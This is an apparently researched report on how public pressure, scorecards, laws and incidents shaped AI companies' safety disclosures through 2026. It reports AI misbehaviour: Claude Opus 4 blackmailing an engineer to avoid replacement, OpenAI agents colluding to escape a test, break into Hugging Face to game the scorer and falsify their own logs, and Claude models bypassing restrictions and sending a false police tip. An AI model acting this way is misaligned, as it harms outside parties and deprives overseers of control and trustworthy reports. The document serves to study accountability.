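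xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the release. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that no safety report existed, so xAI evidently didn't make much noise about it. The card contained some serious findings. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, against 22% for human experts. On a test that presses models to lie, the version sold to developers contradicted its own stated beliefs on 43% of the questions. The card also described filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

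Publishing model cards soon became normal at xAI, which issued the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November.

It's less clear that xAI became more careful. It published a risk framework along with its first card, which allowed it to deploy a model as long as the model's dishonesty rate on the lying test was below 50%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, argues that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model's card, xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because people would mainly use the model for programming. The critique observed that xAI had broken its own rule. Outsiders knew this only because xAI had published both the rule and the score.

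xAI published the card critics had asked for, but it may have had other reasons to do so. European obligations had taken effect 18 days earlier, and the card mentions customers in the EU. Business buyers may also have wanted a card. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its customers, tells them to consult xAI's card and warns that its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it sells directly. California's law is a likely reason for later documents, since xAI (2025) said in its December framework that it complied with that law. Without these legal and commercial pressures, the criticism might have achieved less or taken longer.

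### Demands to stop

Other protesters have asked for much more than a document. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop its race towards more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too.

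Trazzi's request was clever because a conditional promise would have bound DeepMind only if its rivals agreed. It was also partly a request for disclosure, since the public would have learned where Hassabis stood. The strikes attracted news coverage, but neither company announced that it would do what the strikers asked, and there is no sign that either changed what it published about safety.

The most recent case targets Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. No change at Anthropic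 has been publicly linked to the statement, but it is less than three weeks old. Its success will also be hard to judge, because the main complaint is about the company's whole strategy rather than any one document.

The table sets out what followed the pressure in each case, whether or not the pressure caused it.

| Case | Time to response | Change in disclosure | Change in practice | Other likely causes |
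|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit terms (press) | About a week | Whistleblowing policy published later | Clause dropped, most former staff released | Staff anger, legal risk |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (press) | One week after Fortune's article | Short card, then a longer one | None visible | Google had promised a card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (protest, letter) | Same day as the letter for testers' names; 81 days for Gemini 3 | Testers named; next card on time | UK institute got early access to Gemini 3 | New laws, revised framework |
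| Grok 4 (rivals, press) | 42 days after release | First card, then regular cards | Little visible; xAI soon broke its own limit | EU rules, business buyers |
| Hunger strikes | No public agreement | None visible | None visible | |
| Statement on Anthropic | None known so far | None visible | None visible | |

Companies gave in to demands about documents, names and contract terms, but not to any that would have slowed a product, which fits the campaigners' reasoning. The success rate is probably lower than the table suggests, because these are famous cases and complaints that companies ignored are easy to forget. Pressure also hasn't prevented a broader retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments.

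### Did the blackmail story make companies more secretive?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card describing a test in which researchers gave the model a job at a fictional company. The model could learn from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few options. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and in one version of the test it made this threat in 84% of runs.

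The finding led to alarming headlines about Claude, while companies that had never published such a test got no such headlines. This is the incentive that worried Johnston. An executive at another laboratory could reasonably have decided to leave the next similar result out of the system card.

There is no public evidence that any developer disclosed less because of the coverage of Claude's blackmail. About a month later, Anthropic itself released a larger study that put other companies' models in similar situations. Nolan reported that top systems from OpenAI, Google and others also frequently resorted to blackmail. Anthropic would probably have dropped the topic if it regretted its openness, though it did benefit from showing that the problem wasn't unique to Claude.

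Other developers also published uncomfortable results after the story broke. xAI, which previously had no model card, reported Grok 4's dishonesty rate. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved one of four challenges testing stealth and three of eleven testing awareness of its own situation. A model would need both abilities to deceive its developers.

Some of the best-known lapses came before the blackmail story, so it can't have caused them. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. In April it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan describes Meta's model card for Llama 4, also released in April, as about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

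All this is only mildly reassuring, because the effect would be hard to see from outside. A team might decide not to run a vivid scenario, or might describe the result in language too dull to make the news, and readers wouldn't notice either choice. Researchers could look for omissions by comparing the tests in each company's successive system cards before and after May 2025 and asking what happened to any that disappeared. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

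Journalists could reduce the risk in the meantime. When a company reports an alarming result, they can ask every other leading developer whether it has run the same test and what it found, then name those that refuse to answer. The company that published would still get an unpleasant headline, but so would competitors that refused to answer.

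## Does grading companies against promises and laws change what they publish?

Graders ask many companies the same questions and publish the results, whereas a campaign usually targets one company over one document. A company that has done nothing newsworthy can therefore still look bad beside its rivals. Researchers have graded AI companies on their openness, their promises to governments and their general approach to safety. Since January 2026, California law has required some of the disclosures that graders had been asking for.

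### How grading could work

Graders start with a fixed list of specific questions, called indicators, such as whether a developer names the outsiders who tested its model. They apply the same standard to every company, publish the scores, and grade again later to see who has improved. Companies learn exactly how to improve their scores, and they find it harder to call a disclosure impossible once a rival has made it. Graders have to give an unflattering answer the same credit as a flattering one, or they discourage companies from being candid.

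Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, expect scores to work largely through other people. Journalists, customers, investors and officials can use them to press a company, and employees who want more openness can cite them in internal arguments. The paper cites a 2022 study by Kogen of an index that graded 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the graders' internal documents, interviewed people from companies and civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. The interviews are useful evidence, but people who agree to discuss a ranking may be the ones who took it most seriously.

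### The face-analysis audit

The best-designed test of public grading is years old and concerned a much simpler kind of AI. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

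*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
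| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies did so within about six months. The biggest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst errors in the audit, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The evidence that the audit caused these changes is stronger than the evidence for most of the AI campaigns, where companies rarely acknowledge their critics.

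The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have started out even worse and improved just as fast. Two companies also make a small comparison group. The researchers didn't choose the first audit's targets at random, but partly for their market position. The named companies might also have tuned their products to this kind of test. They didn't have the original photographs, but the published paper explained how to build a similar set.

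The fix turned out to be narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, during mass protests over racial injustice, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of face recognition to the police. The protests were probably the main reason, although civil rights groups had been citing the audit for two years.

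The auditors could measure errors themselves because anyone could pay to use these products. People who grade safety disclosure usually have to rely on what companies choose to publish, so a company can raise its score by writing more without making its models safer.

### Three rounds of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to grade AI companies on disclosure. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Only a small share of the indicators cover safety testing, so a company can score high without disclosing much about its model's dangers.

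| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies wrote reports; researchers searched for the other 6 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 41 |

In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies earned on average only 24% of the available points on risks and 26% on risk mitigations.

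For the second edition, Bommasani and colleagues kept the indicators and scoring standards, but instead of searching for the information themselves, they asked 19 companies to write reports, and 14 agreed. The average score rose by 21 points. Each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the rise. The remaining seven points or so could reflect documents published since the first round, or existing information that the researchers had missed. The change in which companies took part explains little of the rise, since the eight in both rounds gained 19 points on average.

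These new disclosures are good evidence that an index can change what companies publish. Companies wrote the reports because the researchers asked for them, and used them to answer the researchers' questions. AI21 Labs, for example, released its first model card for its model Jurassic-2 during the exercise. Most of the new disclosures have no other obvious cause.

It is less clear that the public scores led companies to disclose more. The six companies that were new in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point below the returning companies. If embarrassment over a bad score had been the main cause, the returning companies should have been further ahead. The newcomers had volunteered and could have learned from the first edition, so the two groups aren't fully comparable, but the small gap suggests that a detailed request may by itself get companies to disclose a lot. Some companies also told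 the researchers they took part because their customers were asking about transparency.

Companies tended to earn the easier points. Of the 14 companies, 12 described their model's risks and 8 demonstrated them, but only 5 earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm and only 4 earned the one for evaluating intentional harm. OpenAI's total rose by one point. When companies explained why they wouldn't answer a question, some cited legal exposure or trade secrets. Others said they didn't have the information, or that getting lawyers, engineers and executives to approve its release was too much work.

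Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell by 17 points, reversing most of the earlier gain, but they had also made many of the questions harder. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with a partial description of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, and the six that didn't scored about half as much on average. Some of those six, such as xAI and Midjourney, were also new to the index.

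The fall is much smaller among companies that appear in both editions. Those nine lost about 6 points on average. Seven of them wrote their own reports both times, and those seven lost only about 2 points, on harder questions. Within this group, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. So some of the industry's most important companies probably became much more secretive in 2025, but the index doesn't show that the whole industry did.

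Some companies published less than before on comparable questions. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta disclosed which kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in its model Llama 2, but published nothing similar for Llama 4. In the system card for its model o3, OpenAI also wrote much less about how it enforces its rules on misuse than it had in the card for GPT-4.

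Companies were still much more likely to report what their models could do than what risks they posed. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and Google was not one of them.

Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, an index would do most to increase disclosure at companies that are behind and worried about their reputation. It evidently had little effect on xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points each.

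The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask how the developer made and tested the model. Such customers may increase disclosure more than the ranking does, although a published list of indicators could help them decide what to ask for.

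### Grading companies on their promises

Grading companies on their own promises avoids the objection that a transparency index can include questions they never agreed to answer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House secured, mostly in 2023. They used the original wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

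The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe its security measures. Some signatories do little model development, so promises about protecting weights didn't fit them well. The study covers one round, so it can't show whether grading changed anything.

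The later transparency index offers weak evidence that it can. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies described how they protected their models from theft, and report that the index led some of them to disclose this for the first time. Companies have a plausible reason to keep security details private, but Wan and colleagues think they can describe security at this level of detail with little or no loss of protection. The two studies covered different companies and used different standards, so the difference in their results doesn't measure progress.

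Other graders judge safety more broadly. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades, and the best grade in the summer 2025 edition was Anthropic's C+. These grades can cover more than a count of published documents, but they depend more on opinion, and a company may not know exactly what would have earned it a B. Poor grades evidently did not prevent the retreat from safety commitments that the institute reported in July 2026.

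AI Lab Watch, run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophes. It caught xAI breaking its own limit on dishonesty, but only after the company released the model. Cases of a company publicly crediting the project with a change are hard to find.

Newer scorecards cover narrower subjects. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) grades Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on what they publish about whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. All three now report something on this, but Anthropic defines some of the key measures differently, so their results are hard to compare. The scoring is also fairly subjective, because two of the researchers assigned scores from 1 to 5 without defining what a 2, 3 or 4 meant. *Silent Updates* (2026), which grades what companies disclose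 about their models after release, warns that a low score shows a lack of public evidence and doesn't prove misconduct, a caution that applies to nearly every scorecard of this kind.

### When disclosure is a legal duty

Unlike a bad grade, breaking a disclosure law may lead to a fine. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must explain what kind of material they left out.

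Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life, and submit the summaries of risks from internal use described earlier. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the version she and legislators agreed on, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These requirements start on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance to examine yet.

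European rules rely more on disclosure to officials. Developers whose models pose the most serious risks must assess those risks and report serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice, which includes giving the office a detailed report on each such model. But Wan and colleagues point out that the law requires little disclosure to the public. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing the other information they document. The office has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

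Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that didn't. The code doesn't explain this gap, because it appeared only midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet affected the results. They did find one change that closely matches the code. Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code says developers must consider, to its safety framework. A legal text can therefore influence which risks a company writes about, even if it doesn't require the company to publish its test results.

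### The complaint against OpenAI

Under SB 53, a company can be penalised for breaking its own published safety plan. In February 2026, the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's campaign group, tried to use this by alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on such models to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Johnston called this especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

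OpenAI denied breaking the law. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model both posed a high cybersecurity risk and could work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

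The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding for or against OpenAI seems to have followed. The complaint led OpenAI to defend its interpretation in public, but it is hard to identify any test result or safeguard that became public because of it.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. Vague promises are harder for critics to check than precise ones, because the company can argue about what it meant. If regulators punish broken promises but accept vague ones, lawyers will advise companies to be vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. That would help here too, especially if the state set some of the wording.

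Officials can also use older laws to ask for information. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. They believed OpenAI might have violated consumer protection, data privacy and other laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. An attorney general who asks questions under these laws is harder to ignore than a campaigner, because an investigation or a lawsuit may follow.

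### Why critics want audits as well

A law can require a company to publish a report, but someone still has to check that the report is accurate and complete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the public can't do this from published documents. A reader usually can't tell exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it toned down or left out a bad result. Some of the missing details should stay confidential, and others mean little to non-experts.

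Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors secure access to private material, including the models themselves, training records and interviews with staff. The auditors would check the company's claims and publish a conclusion, with sensitive details removed. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

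In a letter of 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations asked US Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. They welcomed companies' recent voluntary steps towards transparency, but objected that these go only as far as the companies allow.

Compulsory audits would also reduce the risk that a duty to publish discourages companies from testing. An auditor with the power to choose the tests can run ones that a company might avoid, and the public knows that someone has checked even if it never sees the full results.

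But audits could easily become a formality. Companies may look for lenient auditors, and an auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that a separate body oversee the auditors. Qualified people are also scarce, so if a law required thorough audits of every large developer now, the audits would probably be superficial.

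## What makes companies report incidents caused by their models?

Even an auditor may not know to ask about an incident. The company may not have noticed it, and the people affected may not realise that an AI model was responsible. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had interfered with other organisations' systems, and the dates help explain how the news came out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

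In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents with a test called ExploitGym. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Outsiders who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
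| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None known |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the hacking test and advise that it needn't stop | None known |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service | JFrog, which makes the software, hears about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
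| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems | None known |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible | The public |
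| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe activity going back to May at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside investigators publish theirs | The public |

Hugging Face went public first because it had caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) used a log of more than 17,000 events to explain what the attacker had reached. The company could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose model it was. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

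### How much of the delay was deliberate?

A week later James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relayed a claim that OpenAI had let ten days pass after the break-in before telling Hugging Face that its models were responsible. The count is about right, but for nearly all of that time OpenAI apparently didn't know. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on another service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role that day and told the public the next day.

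This is OpenAI's own account, and nobody independent has checked it in full. Still, Hugging Face took part in the conversations of 17 and 20 July, so it could have contradicted a false account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he said this before OpenAI disclosed the warnings it had missed.

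Those warnings make OpenAI's ignorance look less excusable. Staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. It has conceded that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The economic models assume a single decision-maker, but at OpenAI the information was split between teams, and those in a position to warn outsiders apparently never had all of it.

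On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw but didn't tell the public that its agents had exploited it. Telling the software's maker first is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and publishing the flaw before a fix would have helped attackers. But OpenAI could have warned people about the agents' behaviour without describing the flaw. It's hard to know whether such a warning would have made Hugging Face any safer.

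The first public acknowledgement was also selective. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the post left out that Hugging Face's evidence had helped OpenAI make the connection. It also left out that two weeks earlier, OpenAI's security staff had investigated a compromise of the company's own software by agents in a previous run of the same test. The full report took another five weeks, which isn't long for an investigation of this size, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole wait to reluctance.

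### Why OpenAI came forward

By 20 July, OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent. Hugging Face had the server name and the attacker's logs, and law enforcement had received a complaint. If OpenAI had said nothing and Hugging Face had then identified it, the concealment would have drawn worse coverage than the break-in. California's incident-reporting rule doesn't explain why OpenAI posted publicly, since those reports go to the state.

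OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway. The alert that started its investigation came from its own systems, and the stolen credentials would probably have led it to Hugging Face even without the notice of 16 July. But when a company discloses an incident that its victim already has evidence of, outsiders learn little about what the company would do if the victim had none.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, then asked for far more detail, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, asked for a detailed transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, posted a list of 13 things to explore. The same day, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report.

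OpenAI had already promised on 21 July to share more when its investigation was complete, so the critics deserve little credit for the existence of a report. They probably had more influence on its form. On 28 July the evaluator METR published a post on what an independent investigation of such an incident could cover. The next day OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood carry one out, and six of its seven questions closely resembled ones in METR's post. OpenAI and the investigators had presumably been talking already, since the investigators arrived that evening. They included Greenblatt, who had been pressing OpenAI in public.

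OpenAI met only part of the demand. The two August reports ran to 37 and 91 pages, but the public got short excerpts of the agents' reasoning rather than Schulman's detailed transcript. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### What the investigators added

The three investigators were Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

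The most important correction was to OpenAI's July account of motive, which said its models were looking for the test answers. The investigators found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning. But 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so OpenAI's first account was incomplete rather than baseless. An AI model classified these motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely.

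They also found that agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they spotted were small experiments. The finding still matters for disclosure, because a company that reviews its logs has to be able to trust them. If OpenAI's agents try to disguise what they did, fixing a leaky test environment won't be enough.

### What limited them

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, which was more than anyone could have read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found errors in its work and thought it sometimes judged the agents too charitably. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

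OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the software service that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These are sensible dates for studying the break-in, but they left out the signs in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation. So the investigators could explain what the agents did but couldn't test OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

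For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this was too narrow, and on the third visit, in mid-August, they received a set of 1,196. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that their understanding of the events "shifted greatly" as a result. If OpenAI had held them to the two days it first planned, they would have published a substantially different and worse account.

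The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't rerun the situation to see what set off the behaviour. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too, which was a reasonable safety measure.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version. METR stated that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

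The investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their admission suggests that readers should trust the findings more than the tone, including the praise for OpenAI's openness. Cotra herself wrote afterwards that the world shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing to invite investigators and share data.

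### What came out in September

More incidents from May emerged after the two reports. On 11 September the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published evidence of what they called an undisclosed attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* lists their investigation alongside an update that Ruby Central, which runs the service, posted the same day. Ruby Central called the episode a "spam-publishing campaign", so it had evidently noticed the activity but may not have known what was behind it. Moon's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience.

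*Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA, reported on 16 September that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, citing researchers who had reviewed the activity. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its August report, which described how agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. OpenAI said it had no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July break-in. It presented the activity on both dates as attempts to find files and reach the internet, and the search for weaknesses in the site itself was more serious.

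It's unclear whether OpenAI knew about that search, or about RubyGems, when it published in August. If it did, it withheld something its victims would have wanted to know. If it didn't, it had searched its own records for several weeks and missed attacks that outsiders then found. Either way, METR and Redwood could hardly have caught the omission, because May was outside the period they reviewed.

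### Anthropic searches its own records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's acknowledgement, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity testing.

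The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI's incident prompted the review, or at least its publication. Once one leading developer had admitted such an incident, outsiders were bound to ask the others whether they had had any. Publishing also gave Anthropic a chance to explain its own cases before someone else found them.

Anthropic then searched much more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases, all in tests that the same partner had built. In one, a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which gave them some reason to treat their targets as unreal. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test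 environment and alerts a person.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report looks like a continuation of the summer's reviews, and no victim is known to have forced Anthropic to publish it. What a company finds in its logs depends on what it searches for. A search for escapes could easily miss a model that misuses a website while it is allowed online.

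In one of these cases, from July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had the tip, but they needed Anthropic to tell them that an AI company's model had invented it. Their complaint covers both detection and reporting, which call for different remedies. If Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of the two months, it needed better monitoring. If it knew and waited until it had finished a larger review, it should have told the police first and the public later, because a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time well before anyone has written a report.

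### Who can reveal what

Hugging Face could prove that an attack had happened and what the attacker had taken, and it published within days because its users needed to protect themselves. Its evidence also made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent. But most victims can't prove as much. The Philadelphia police had a message that looked like spam, and Ruby Central had what it called a spam campaign.

Anthropic could find incidents that no victim had recognised, which is the main advantage of a company searching its own records. But it also decided what to look for, when to stop and how to describe the harm, so readers of its October report can't tell what a different search would have found.

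Invited investigators are best at explaining why something happened, if they get enough data. METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, which Hugging Face couldn't have done from its own logs. But METR and Redwood were in a poor position to judge OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI had set the terms of their investigation.

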